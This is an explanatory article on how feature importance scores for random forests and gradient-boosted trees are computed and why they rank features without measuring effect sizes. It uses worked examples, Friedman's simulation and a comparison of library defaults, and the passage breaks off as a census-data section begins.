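# Feature importance in tree ensembles: why the scores rank features but do not measure the size of their effects

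## How tree ensembles are built and how their features are scored

A feature importance score is a number that summarises how much one input mattered to a predictive model. Such scores are most common for tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds of ensemble are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes tree-based models as the most popular non-linear predictive models in use, with applications from finance and medicine to supply chains. Most software for training them also provides importance scores, usually as a sorted list or a bar chart.

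Even where the bars in a feature importance chart rank features correctly, their lengths rarely measure effect sizes, though people often read them that way. A bar for income that is twice as long as the bar for age rarely means that income matters twice as much. This is because several of the scores are running totals that an algorithm accumulates as it builds the trees.

### A single tree

A decision tree predicts by sorting examples through a set of splits. Each split is a yes/no question about one feature, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres. Every example starts at the first split, called the root, and goes one way if the answer is yes and the other way if it is no. It passes through any further splits until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds the predicted number.

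In a hypothetical set of twenty flats, monthly rent depends only on size and whether the flat has a garden. Ten flats are small and ten are large, and one in each group has a garden.

| | No garden | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 euros (9 flats) | 900 euros (1 flat) |
| Large | 800 euros (9 flats) | 1,100 euros (1 flat) |

A large flat rents for 200 euros more than a small one, and a garden adds 300 euros. A feature's effect is how much the model's prediction changes when that feature changes and the other stays fixed. In a model that reproduces these rents, the garden therefore has a larger effect (300 euros) than size (200 euros).

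The algorithm starts by predicting the mean rent, 730 euros, for every flat, which gives a summed squared error of 362,000. It then tries each available split, predicting the mean rent on each side. Splitting on size gives means of 630 and 830 euros and lowers the error by 200,000. Splitting on the garden gives means of 700 and 1,000 euros and lowers it by 162,000. Size lowers the error more, so it becomes the root. Splitting each half on the garden then removes another 81,000 per half, after which the tree predicts every rent exactly.

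Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it picks the best split at each step without considering later ones. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the widely used boosting library XGBoost, explains that enumerating all possible trees is intractable, so the algorithm adds one split at a time. For a numerical feature such as floor area, it sorts the examples by value and scans the possible thresholds in order. The tutorial acknowledges that this approach fails in some edge cases because it considers only one feature at a time. A feature that matters only in combination with another can look useless at the root.

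### What a split is worth

The 200,000 and the two 81,000s are gains. A split's gain is how much it reduces the training loss, and a feature's total gain is the sum of the gains from all its splits. Under squared error, the gain has a simple formula.

Suppose n examples reach a split, a share p of them goes one way, and the means of the two groups differ by D. The overall mean lies between the group means, at a distance of (1−p)·D from the first and p·D from the second. Predicting the group means instead of the overall mean removes that squared distance once for every example in the group, so

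gain = n·p·(1−p)²·D² + n·(1−p)·p²·D² = n·p(1−p)·D²

This comes to 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 200², or 200,000, for the root of the rent tree and 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 300², or 81,000, for each garden split.

The gain is proportional to the square of the effect, D, so other things equal, a feature with three times the effect of another produces nine times the gain. The formula multiplies the squared effect by the number of examples that reach the split and by p(1−p), which measures how evenly they divide. This last term is 0.25 when the examples divide 50/50, 0.09 when they divide 10/90, and just under 0.01 when they divide 1/99. A feature that separates 1% of the examples from the rest therefore needs about five times the effect of an evenly divided one to produce the same gain.

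If every feature in a model split the same number of examples in the same proportions, gain would rank the features correctly by effect size, but it would grow with the square of the effect. Effects of 1, 2 and 3 would produce gains of 1, 4 and 9, and taking square roots would recover the relative sizes. When the splits differ, the ranking can also be wrong. The garden has the larger effect on rent but the smaller total gain, because only two flats in twenty have one.

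D is the difference between two group means at one node, and it equals the feature's effect only if the groups are otherwise alike. This holds for the invented flats, where gardens are as common among small flats as among large ones. If most gardens belonged to large flats, D for a garden split at the root would include part of the effect of size.

The formula also covers trees for yes/no outcomes grown with the Gini index, a common measure of impurity, the degree to which a node mixes the two classes. The index is 2r(1−r), where r is the share of one class. This is twice the variance of the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so the reduction across the node is 2·n·p(1−p)·D², where D is now the difference in r between the two groups.

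### Forests and boosting

A single tree that grows until it fits every training example usually fits the noise as well. Random forests reduce this problem by averaging many trees. *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes two sources of randomness in how the trees are built. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the training examples with replacement, and at each split the algorithm may search only a random subset of the features. The trees then make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel in the average. The size of the subset affects the importance scores because, when the strongest feature is left out, weaker ones win splits they would otherwise have lost. By default, scikit-learn searches every feature at each split for regression, and for classification it searches a random subset whose size is the square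 root of the total number of features.

Gradient boosting adds trees up instead of averaging them. Under squared error, the model starts from the mean, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats. This fraction is the learning rate. If it is 0.1 and the first tree is the one above, the large flat with a garden starts at 730 euros against a true rent of 1,100. The tree's correction is 370 euros, of which the model applies 37, leaving 333 for later trees. All the other errors also shrink to nine tenths of their size, so the second tree finds the same split on size, with a D of 180 instead of 200. A boosted model's total gain is a sum over many such repeated splits with shrinking gains, which introduces its own distortions. Boosting normally uses shallow trees, while forests use deep ones.

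The XGBoost tutorial explains that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained. Each is a collection of trees with splits, so the same feature importance scores apply to both.

### Gain under other losses

For yes/no outcomes, boosting libraries usually replace squared error with logistic loss, and the trees then add up to log-odds, which a further formula turns into a probability. XGBoost copes with any smooth loss by computing two numbers for each example. One is g, the slope of the loss at the current prediction, and the other is h, its curvature (the first and second derivatives). Write G and H for the sums of g and h over the examples on one side of a split, with subscripts for left and right. The gain is then

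gain = ½·[ G_L²/(H_L+λ) + G_R²/(H_R+λ) − (G_L+G_R)²/(H_L+H_R+λ) ] − γ

Here λ is a penalty that pulls the numbers in the leaves towards zero, and γ is a fixed penalty for each additional leaf. A split is not worth making if its gain, before γ is subtracted, is less than γ.

This looks nothing like n·p(1−p)·D², but it has the same structure. Set λ and γ to zero. The best value for each leaf is then w = −G/H. If H without a subscript is the total for both sides, and q is the left side's share of it, the expression rearranges to

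gain = ½·H·q(1−q)·(w_L − w_R)²

Here total curvature replaces the number of examples, and the difference between leaf values replaces D. With squared error as the tutorial writes it, every h equals 2 and the formula reduces exactly to n·p(1−p)·D². With logistic loss, h is r(1−r), where r is the probability that the model currently predicts. An example with a predicted probability of 50% has an h of 0.25, and one at 1% has an h of about 0.01, so examples with predictions near 0 or 1 add little to any feature's gain.

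The penalty λ lowers the gain of rare features by the largest percentage, although it does not change any feature's effect in the data. In the example of the twenty flats, with the mean rent as the starting prediction and each h equal to 1, setting λ to 1 lowers the gain of the size split by 9% and the combined gain of the two garden splits by 52%. The garden splits lose more because each isolates a single flat, and adding 1 to the denominator halves the term for a leaf with one flat.

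The loss also determines the unit of the gain. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study that forecasts Singapore's current economic growth, defines a feature's importance in XGBoost as the sum of the gains at every node that splits on it, across all trees. It adds that when the loss is based on absolute errors, the gain measures the improvement in absolute deviations. Gains from models with different losses are therefore not on a common scale.

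### The scores

The rent tree is small enough to compute every score by hand. Permutation importance here is the average over all possible shuffles, with error measured as mean squared error.

| Score | How it is computed | Size | Garden | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the prediction | Change in output when the feature changes | 200 | 300 | euros |
| Split count | Number of splits on the feature | 1 | 2 | none |
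| Total gain | Sum of the gains of those splits | 200,000 | 162,000 | squared euros |
| Average gain | Total gain divided by split count | 200,000 | 81,000 | squared euros |
| Total cover | Sum of h over the examples at those splits, with h = 1 | 20 | 20 | flats |
| Permutation importance | Error after shuffling minus error before | 20,000 | 16,200 | squared euros |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Average size of the feature's SHAP values | 100 | 54 | euros |

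Only the split count puts the same feature first as the effects do, and that is an accident of the order of the splits. The garden has two splits because the algorithm split on size at the root and then had to split on the garden separately in each half. If it had split on the garden first, size would have had two splits and the garden one, and the predictions would have been the same. Split counts also favour features with many distinct values, because a tree can split on floor area several times along one path but on a yes/no feature only once. Google's *Variable importances*, a page from its course on decision trees, warns that a high count may mean a model has failed to generalise from a feature, as when the feature is an identifier for each example.

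A feature's average gain can fall when a model uses the feature more. If size gets one extra split with a gain of 10,000, its total gain rises from 200,000 to 210,000, but its average gain drops from 200,000 to 105,000. *Predicting Residential Rents in Dakar Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses average gain and explains that a yes/no variable with a few decisive splits can outscore a continuous variable that the model uses often, but with less effect each time. Average gain is a reasonable thing to measure, but it does not show a variable's whole contribution.

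Cover measures how many training examples pass through a feature's splits. The *xgb.plot.tree* page of XGBoost's R manual defines it as the sum of second-order gradients in a node, which is H again. Under squared loss, according to an XGBoost manual page on the R Project site, this sum equals the number of examples. That implies an h of 1, and so a squared error with a factor of ½ in front. The factor rescales every gain equally and leaves the shares unchanged, provided λ and γ are zero. Under logistic loss, a thousand examples at a predicted 50% have a cover of 250, and a thousand at 1% have a cover of about 10.

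Unlike the scores so far, permutation importance requires running the model on data. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each flat receives the garden entry of a randomly chosen flat, and records how much worse the predictions become. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, did this for each tree using its out-of-bag cases, the examples left out of that tree's bootstrap sample. *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance* (Niyaghi, 2018) quotes a definition of the raw score as the average loss of correct votes per tree. Analysts now differ in which data and error measure they use, and the score has the same unit as the error measure.

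In the rent tree, shuffling a feature changes a flat's entry with probability 2p(1−p), and each change adds a squared error of D², so permutation importance, the expected rise in mean squared error, is 2p(1−p)·D². This is exactly twice the gain per flat. Many guides recommend moving from gain to permutation importance, for good reasons, but the move leaves the effect squared and still multiplied by how evenly the feature divides the data. Measuring the rise in mean absolute error instead removes the square and gives 2p(1−p)·|D|, which is 100 for size and 54 for the garden.

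SHAP values start from single predictions. They rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For one flat, begin with the average prediction and reveal the features one at a time, noting how the expected output changes at each step. The order of revelation can matter, so average over all orders:

SHAP value of feature j = average over all orderings of [ E(output | j and the features before it) − E(output | the features before it) ]

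For the large flat with a garden, the starting point is the average of 730 euros. Revealing the size first raises the expectation to 830, and revealing the garden then raises it to 1,100. Revealing the garden first raises it to 1,000, and revealing the size then raises it to 1,100. Both orders credit size with 100 euros and the garden with 270, and adding these credits to the average gives the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues call this property local accuracy. They also want consistency, which means that if a model changes so that it relies more on a feature, the feature's attribution must not fall. Among methods that divide a prediction into a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have both properties (and a third, which they call trivial).

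The garden's SHAP value is 270 although its effect is 300, because SHAP values measure distance from the average flat, and the average flat has a tenth of a garden. Flats without one get −30. The effect is still there, as the difference between 270 and −30. It disappears at the next step, when an analyst wants a single score for the whole model and averages the absolute values over the data, as *midr* and other software papers define the global SHAP score. *midr* (2025), which introduces an R package for interpreting black-box models, gives the formula as

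mean absolute SHAP of feature j = (1/n)·Σ |SHAP value of j for example i|

One flat in ten contributes 270 and nine in ten contribute 30, so the average is 54. In general, a yes/no feature in an additive model scores 2p(1−p)·|D|, where p is the share of flats that have the feature and D is the difference it makes to the output. The score no longer squares D, which is an improvement, and it is in the same unit as the output, but it still depends on how common the feature is. When features carry overlapping information, the score also tends to concentrate on whichever of them the model picked at its early splits, as *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains.

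For classifiers, XGBoost's SHAP values add up to the raw margin, which is in units of log-odds when the model uses logistic loss. A SHAP value of 0.7 then raises a predicted probability of 50% to about 67%, but raises one of 2% to only about 4%.

Different importance scores use different units, so their raw values cannot be compared directly. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026), an astrophysics study, normalises the scores from each of four importance estimators before comparing them. It also notes that permutation scores can be slightly negative in finite samples. scikit-learn's *Feature importances with a forest of trees* compares impurity-based and permutation scores on one forest. Both methods identify the same features as most important, but the relative sizes of the scores differ.

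### What the libraries report

Few users deliberately choose among these scores. Most use the default, which differs between libraries and even between versions of the same library.

XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five types of importance score. The functions `get_score` and `plot_importance` default to "weight", which is the number of splits that use a feature. "Gain" and "cover" are averages per split, and "total_gain" and "total_cover" are the corresponding sums. `get_score` omits features that no split uses, so a reader has to fill in their zeros. XGBoost's scikit-learn-style wrapper has an attribute called `feature_importances_`. The current reference lists the same five options for it without naming a default, but an older copy of the wrapper's source code defaults to average gain.

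In R, XGBoost instead reports "Gain" as each feature's fraction of the total gain, according to *Feature importance*, the manual page for `xgb.importance`. The code in XGBoost's *R/xgb.importance.R* confirms this. The function divides total gain, total cover and split count each by its own sum, then sorts the table by the gain fraction. For the rent tree, a Python user would therefore report "gain" as 200,000 and 81,000, while an R user would report it as 0.55 and 0.45.

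LightGBM, another boosting library, uses the word in a third way. Its Python version defaults to "split", a raw count of splits, and its "gain" is an unnormalised total. The R function, documented in LightGBM's *lgb.importance* (2025), returns gain, cover and frequency together as relative percentages unless the user turns the percentages off.

scikit-learn reports mean decrease in impurity, or MDI. This is total gain under another name: the library weights each split's decrease in impurity by the fraction of samples that reach it, averages over the trees, and scales the scores so that they sum to 1. The guide's passage on boosting is a little misleading here, since it gives the basic idea as counting how often a feature appears in split points and then computes the impurity-based score all the same. Permutation importance is a separate function that the user has to call.

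| Library and function | Default score | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, Python, `get_score` and `plot_importance` | Split count | No |
| XGBoost, R, `xgb.importance` | Total gain, total cover and split count, sorted by gain | Each sums to 1 |
| LightGBM, Python, `feature_importances_` | Split count | No |
| LightGBM, R, `lgb.importance` | Total gain, cover and split count | Percentages |
| scikit-learn, `feature_importances_` | MDI | Sums to 1 |

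Normalising the scores makes the lists easier to read but removes any remaining information about size, so a model whose features all have small effects can get the same scores as one whose features all have large effects. If a large flat cost 2 euros more than a small one and a garden added 3, every gain would be ten thousand times smaller, but the shares would still be 0.55 and 0.45.

One reason people expect effect sizes from `xgb.importance` may be that it returns them for linear models, which XGBoost can also fit. For those models, the function returns the coefficients, which are effects per unit of each feature. The manual warns that the features must be on the same scale before anyone ranks them by coefficient. A user who switches to trees calls the same function but gets a different kind of number.

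### Two meanings of "rank"

scikit-learn's guide opens its explanation of feature importance with the "relative rank (i.e. depth)" of a feature in a tree. Rank in this sense is a position among the splits: size is at the root of the rent tree and the garden is one level down. The other sense is a place in the sorted list of scores, where the garden comes first by split count and second by total gain.

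A split's depth affects its gain through n, the number of examples that reach it, because every example passes through the root and fewer reach each split below it. But n is one factor among several, so a deep split with a large D can have a higher gain than a shallow one with a small D. According to its guide, scikit-learn scores features by combining the fraction of samples with the decrease in impurity, not by depth. Some other tools offer scores based on depth alone.

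The wording has caused confusion. In 2018 Niyaghi, a doctoral student in statistics, wrote to the scikit-learn mailing list to ask why the library's definition differed from Breiman's and whether the two could rank features very differently. Niyaghi had quoted the passage about depth as scikit-learn's definition, but that passage describes the intuition behind the score and leaves out impurity. From here on, "rank" means a place in the list of scores, and "depth" means a position in the tree.

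### Three questions about a feature

Someone who asks how important the garden is may mean one of three things. The first is how much the model uses the feature. Split count, gain and cover each measure this using a different definition of use, and permutation importance measures it by how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature. These scores are useful for deciding which columns to keep, or for noticing that a model relies on a column it should not have.

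A feature's importance score is different from how far the feature moves a prediction. The direct way to measure that movement is to change the feature in the model's input, hold the rest fixed, and compare the outputs. For the garden, the difference is 300 euros. SHAP values also measure how far a feature moves a prediction, but relative to the average prediction. A feature can move a few predictions a lot and still be of little use to the model overall, because few examples have it.

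A landlord cannot learn from the model how much more rent a flat would bring in if a garden were added. Flats with gardens may also stand on quiet streets, and tenants may be paying mostly for the quiet. If the data contain no column for noise, the model attributes the whole 300 euros to the garden. Its predictions may still be excellent for flats like those in the data, but a new garden beside a main road might add only 50 euros. Estimating that increase requires either an experiment that assigns gardens at random or a good argument that flats with and without gardens do not differ in other ways that affect the rent.

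## A simulation with ten known coefficients

In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula that produces the outcome, so the true effect of every feature is known in advance. In *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), the paper that introduced gradient boosting, Jerome Friedman used such a simulation to check an importance score. He wanted the score to show which inputs a boosted model relies on.

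The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise, with coefficients of −1, +2, −3 and so on to +10. The features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, and the noise was on average as large as the signal. Friedman describes the study as similar to the earlier ones in the paper, which used normally distributed features, 5,000 training examples, trees with 11 leaves and a learning rate of 0.1. If the features and noise are normal, the noise makes up half of the outcome's variance and the weakest feature only 0.13%.

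Friedman repeated the exercise on ten random samples, each time giving the top feature a score of 100 and scaling the others in proportion. The last column of the table lists the square of each average score, for a reason explained below. That column is not in the paper.

| Size of coefficient | Average score | Standard deviation | Score squared, top = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
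| 9 | 90.3 | 4.3 | 81.5 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 4.1 | 64.0 |
| 7 | 69.8 | 3.9 | 48.7 |
| 6 | 62.1 | 2.3 | 38.6 |
| 5 | 51.7 | 2.0 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The ranking was correct in all ten samples. The bars also come close to showing relative effect sizes. A feature with half the top coefficient scores 51.7, and one with a fifth of it scores 22.2. But the scores do not show the direction of an effect, since the feature with a coefficient of −9 scores 90.3, just as one with +9 would. They also do not show absolute effect sizes, because the scaling removes them.

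### The square root

Friedman started from a definition of what the score should measure. If F is the model's output, the ideal importance of feature j is

importance of feature j = √( average of (∂F/∂x_j)² × variance of x_j )

The term ∂F/∂x_j is the slope of the output as feature j changes and the others stay fixed. The formula squares this slope, averages the result over the data, multiplies by the feature's variance and takes the square root. For a linear target, the slope is the coefficient a_j everywhere, so the score is |a_j| times the feature's standard deviation. If all features have the same variance, the ideal scores are proportional to the absolute values of the coefficients.

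The score includes the variance to make features in different units comparable. If an analyst converts floor area from square metres to square feet, the slope shrinks by a factor of about 10.8 and the standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the score does not change.

A tree's output, however, is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one, so it has no useful slopes. Friedman notes that the ideal measure does not strictly exist for such a function. As a substitute, Friedman added up the reductions in squared error from every split on a feature in each tree (the total gain), averaged these totals over the trees, and took the square root as the importance score. Friedman calls the motivation for this substitute purely heuristic and offers the simulation as a partial justification in the simplest setting.

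The substitute works in this setting because the variance of a weighted sum of uncorrelated features is the sum of a_j² × variance of x_j. If each feature has a variance of 1, the ten features contribute 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, for a total of 385. Splits on a feature remove the error that comes from its part of the sum, so once the model fits well, the feature's total gain is proportional to a_j², and its square root is proportional to |a_j|.

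The older measure of importance left out the square root. *Classification and Regression Trees*, the early-1980s book by Leo Breiman, Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone, used the sum itself. The last column of the table shows roughly what Friedman's scores would be without the root. It squares the average scores, which gives slightly lower numbers than averaging the ten squared scores would. The order stays the same, but the weakest feature's score drops from 13.0 to 1.7. An analyst who discards every feature that scores below 5% of the top one would keep all ten features with the root but only eight without it.

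The unrooted numbers are shares of the variance that the model explains. By that measure, the feature with a coefficient of 10 accounts for 26% of the signal and the one with a coefficient of 1 accounts for 0.26%. The first share is a hundred times as large as the second, but a one-unit change in the first feature moves the outcome only ten times as far as a one-unit change in the second.

Taking the square root of the scores does not change their order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the rent tree, the total gain per flat is 10,000 for size and 8,100 for the garden, and the roots are 100 and 90. Each root is the feature's effect multiplied by its standard deviation, which is 200 euros times 0.5 for size and 300 euros times 0.3 for the garden. Size still ranks first, although a garden adds more to the rent.

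Friedman's scores are also slightly too high at the bottom of the table, at 13.0 instead of 10 and 22.2 instead of 20. A likely reason is that some splits fit noise, and even those splits have positive gains on the training data. On the squared scale, the three weakest features each exceed their ideal values by 0.7 to 0.9 points, as expected if noise added a similar amount to every feature. This addition has the largest relative effect on the weakest feature, whose ideal squared score is 1, compared with 100 for the strongest.

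### Which packages take the root

Most current packages follow the older practice. XGBoost and LightGBM define total gain as a sum over splits, with no mention of a square root. *Variable Importance*, a documentation page for the machine-learning platform H2O, doesn't mention one either. It describes adding up the reductions in squared error over all trees and scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1. *Methods and formulas for the model summary*, from the statistics package Minitab, also describes a sum over splits and trees for boosted regression trees. scikit-learn's MDI is also a total without a square root.

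According to *The HPSPLIT Procedure*, from the statistics company SAS, its procedure for single trees takes the square root of the summed reductions and then divides by the largest score. SAS's procedures for forests do not take the root. *The HPFOREST Procedure* explains that Friedman's root returns the score to the scale of the outcome, but can fail on validation data, which the model has not trained on, because a split can make the error worse there and a negative total has no square root. HPFOREST therefore reports the reduction in absolute error alongside the reduction in squared error. HPSPLIT counts negative reductions as zero to avoid the problem. The newer forest procedure, described in SAS's *FOREST Procedure*, also counts them as zero but still averages the sums over trees without a root.

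The most misleading description belongs to CatBoost, another boosting library. CatBoost's documentation describes the default score as the average change in the prediction when the feature's value changes, which sounds like an effect size. The formula underneath takes two leaves on either side of a split, with values v₁ and v₂ and weights c₁ and c₂, and adds up

(v₁ − avr)²·c₁ + (v₂ − avr)²·c₂

where avr is the weighted average of the two values. This is the same quantity as n·p(1−p)·D², with the difference between leaf values as D, and CatBoost takes no root. It then scales the scores to sum to 100. For a model that fitted Friedman's linear target perfectly, the top and bottom features would score about 26 and 0.26, and a user who trusted the description would conclude that one changes the prediction a hundred times as much as the other.

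### Boosting two features by hand

Friedman's simulation is too large to follow split by split, but a model with two features shows the same mechanism. Suppose that

y = 3·x₁ + 1·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent, each equal to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and there is no noise. The model uses trees with a single split and a learning rate of 0.1, and it starts from the mean of y, which is zero.

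At any stage, the remaining error is r₁·x₁ + r₂·x₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the parts of the coefficients that the model has not yet learned. They start at 3 and 1. A split on x₁ separates the examples into two equal groups with mean errors of r₁ and −r₁, so D is 2r₁ and the gain per example is ¼·(2r₁)², or r₁². A split on x₂ has a gain of r₂² per example. The algorithm chooses the split with the larger gain, and the update shrinks that feature's r to nine tenths of its size.

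| Tree | r₁ before | r₂ before | Feature used | Gain per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 1.000 | x₁ | 9.000 |
| 2 | 2.700 | 1.000 | x₁ | 7.290 |
| 3 | 2.430 | 1.000 | x₁ | 5.905 |
| … | … | … | x₁ | … |
| 11 | 1.046 | 1.000 | x₁ | 1.094 |
| 12 | 0.941 | 1.000 | x₂ | 1.000 |
| 13 | 0.941 | 0.900 | x₁ | 0.886 |
| 14 | 0.847 | 0.900 | x₂ | 0.810 |

The first 11 trees all use x₁, because the unlearned part of x₁'s coefficient is still larger than all of x₂'s. From the 12th tree on, the two features alternate. After 100 trees, the model has learned coefficients of 2.99 for x₁ and 0.99 for x₂, and the scores are as follows.

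| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the prediction, from −1 to +1 | 5.98 | 1.98 | 3 to 1 |
| Split count | 55 | 45 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Total gain, per example | 47.4 | 5.26 | 9 to 1 |
| Average gain, per example | 0.861 | 0.117 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Root of total gain | 6.88 | 2.29 | 3 to 1 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 17.9 | 1.98 | 9 to 1 |
| Permutation importance, absolute error | 2.99 | 0.99 | 3 to 1 |
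| Mean absolute SHAP | 2.99 | 0.99 | 3 to 1 |

All the scores rank the features correctly, but their ratios range from 1.2 to 9, when the true ratio is 3. Plotting this model with XGBoost's default in Python would produce two bars of nearly equal length, while an R user would see 0.90 and 0.10.

**Total gain.** Each time a tree uses a feature, the next gain from that feature is 0.9², or 0.81, times the previous one. The gains form a geometric series:

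total gain of feature j = a_j²·(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ a_j²/0.19

The factor 1/0.19, about 5.3, is the same for both features, so their totals have the same ratio as their squared coefficients, 9 to 1.

Total gain also overstates the fall in the model's error by that factor. The variance of y is 10, so the mean squared error can fall by at most 10, yet the gains add up to 52.6. Each gain is recorded as if the model applied the tree's full correction, but the model applies only a tenth of it. For a learning rate of ν, the factor is 1/(ν(2−ν)), which is 1 at a rate of 1 and about 50 at a rate of 0.01. Raw totals from models with different learning rates are therefore not comparable, even when the models make the same predictions.

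**Split count.** A feature receives splits until boosting has worn its remaining part down to the same level as everyone else's. If that level is c, the number of splits is about

split count of feature j ≈ ln(|a_j|/c) / −ln(1−ν)

A feature's split count grows with the logarithm of its coefficient. At a learning rate of 0.1, tripling a coefficient adds 10 or 11 splits and multiplying it by ten adds about 22, however many trees the model has. Feature x₁ stays 10 or 11 splits ahead of x₂ as both counts rise, so the ratio of their counts approaches 1. Total cover has the same ratio here, because every example passes through every one-split tree.

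**Average gain** is the total gain divided by the split count, so it combines the two patterns. The ratio of the average gains is 7.4 to 1, which is neither the ratio of the effects nor the ratio of their squares, and it depends on when training stopped. The averages also keep falling as training continues, because each split in the later trees adds very little to the total gain but still adds one to the count.

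**Permutation importance** squares the effects under squared error but not under absolute error, as in the rent tree. But the 3 to 1 ratio under absolute error depends on the lack of noise. When a feature's effect is small compared with the noise, shuffling the feature makes some errors larger and others smaller, and these changes nearly cancel. The rise in mean absolute error is then roughly proportional to the square of the effect.

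**Mean absolute SHAP.** The SHAP value of x₁ is +2.99 or −2.99 for every example, so its mean absolute value equals the learned coefficient. For a normally distributed feature with a variance of 1, it would be about 0.8 times the coefficient, because many examples lie close to the mean. All ten features in Friedman's simulation have the same distribution, so mean absolute SHAP would reproduce the ratios there too.

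### Adding up gains across trees

The 9 to 1 ratio requires adding the raw gains across trees before normalising them. For boosted models, scikit-learn used to do the reverse, scaling the scores within each tree to sum to 1 and then averaging over the trees. Its *Release History* records that version 0.20, released in September 2018, changed this because the old method gave too much weight to features that appear in later trees.

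The two-feature model shows how much this scaling can matter. When a tree has a single split, the feature it uses gets a scaled score of 1, whether the gain was 9 or 0.00009. Averaging over the trees gives the two features scores of 0.55 and 0.45, which reflect how often each was used in a split rather than its total gain. The old method called these scores impurity-based importance. The same scaling distorts the scores less in a random forest, because every tree predicts the original outcome rather than the small errors left by earlier trees.

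The mistake spread to at least one other library. *SPARK-26721*, a bug report for the data-processing system Apache Spark, notes that Spark's boosted classifier had copied scikit-learn's calculation. The old method may also explain a difference Lyashevska (2017) described in *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, a post to the scikit-learn mailing list. The boosted models from scikit-learn and the R package gbm seemed fairly similar, but their importance plots looked quite different. Lyashevska noted that gbm followed Friedman's formulas and asked how scikit-learn's version worked. At the time, scikit-learn was still normalising tree by tree.

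### Learning rate and number of trees

If training stops after 11 trees, x₂ gets zero on every score. The zeros correctly describe the model, which ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ has a third of the effect of x₁. Stopping at other points gives other ratios between the two features' scores.

| Number of trees | Splits, x₁ and x₂ | Ratio of total gains | Ratio of effects in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
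| 11 | 11 and 0 | no gain for x₂ | no effect for x₂ |
| 20 | 15 and 5 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 30 and 20 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 55 and 45 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 505 and 495 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

The split counts happen to match the true ratio of 3 to 1 after 20 trees, but not after 50. At 20 trees, the model's learned coefficients are 2.38 and 0.41, which exaggerate the true ratio, and mean absolute SHAP accurately reflects this exaggeration. The square root of total gain gives 3.6 to 1, which is closer to the true ratio but further from the model's. Gain is based on each tree's full fit to the remaining error, but the learning rate means that only part of that fit has been added to the model.

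A lower learning rate delays the first split on the weaker feature. At a rate of 0.01, the first 110 trees all split on x₁, so x₂ would have an importance of zero in a model with 100 trees. Having more features delays the weakest one further. If Friedman's ten coefficients belonged to ten independent features with values of ±1, one-split trees with a learning rate of 0.1 would not use the weakest feature until the 149th tree.

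Analysts who tune their models usually avoid the worst of this. In a separate experiment on a more complicated target, Friedman found that the best predictions came from 15 trees at a learning rate of 1, 77 at 0.25, 326 at 0.06 and 855 at 0.03. The number of trees multiplied by the learning rate stays between about 15 and 26. In the two-feature example, x₂ enters when this product reaches roughly 1.1, and the ratio of effects has settled by 10. Lower learning rates also gave better predictions in Friedman's experiment, but the improvement levelled off below about 0.125.

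Continuous features need more trees, because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost*, a tutorial for the software that computes SHAP values, uses a newer test similar to Friedman's, with ten normally distributed features, random coefficients and no noise. With one-split trees and a learning rate of 0.01, the typical error on validation data falls from 2.18 to 0.96 after 1,000 trees and to 0.14 after 10,000, when it is still falling. A second model with deeper trees and a learning rate of 0.02 reaches 0.28 after 500 trees.

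Even the model with 10,000 trees does not recover straight lines. Its curves flatten at both ends, where there are few examples to justify another split. The prediction changes by about the right amount when a feature moves from an average value to a high one, but too little when it moves from a high value to an extreme one. The few examples in the tails hardly affect an importance score, so a bar chart of the scores would not show the flattening.

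### When gain carries magnitude

In both simulations, gain reflects the size of effects on a squared scale, so its square root recovers the ratios between them. This depends on several conditions that the simulations were designed to meet.

- **The effects are additive.** Each feature contributes its own term to the outcome, whatever the values of the others. When features interact, a split's gain can depend on which splits came before it.
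- **The features are uncorrelated.** Otherwise the reduction in error from a split on one feature can include part of another's effect.
- **The features have equal variances.** If x₂ took the values −3 and +3 instead of −1 and +1, it would have the same gain as x₁, although a one-unit change in x₂ would still move the outcome only a third as far.
- **There are enough trees for the learning rate.** With too few, weak features score too low or not at all.

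Friedman's justification also covers only straight-line effects. Suppose a feature's contribution to the outcome is a wave, such as sin(kx), over a range that contains many full waves. Doubling k makes the slopes twice as steep, which doubles Friedman's ideal measure. But the variance of the wave and the total gain of a model that fits it perfectly stay the same. For such a feature, the square root of gain measures how much the contribution typically differs from its average, not how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in the input.

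## A census income model whose importance lists disagree

Census data do not meet the conditions of Friedman's simulation, because people's age, job and marital status are correlated, some features are rare, and nobody knows the true effects. *Getting started*, the tutorial for Google's open-source library Yggdrasil Decision Forests (YDF), trains a boosted model on census data and prints nine lists of importance scores.

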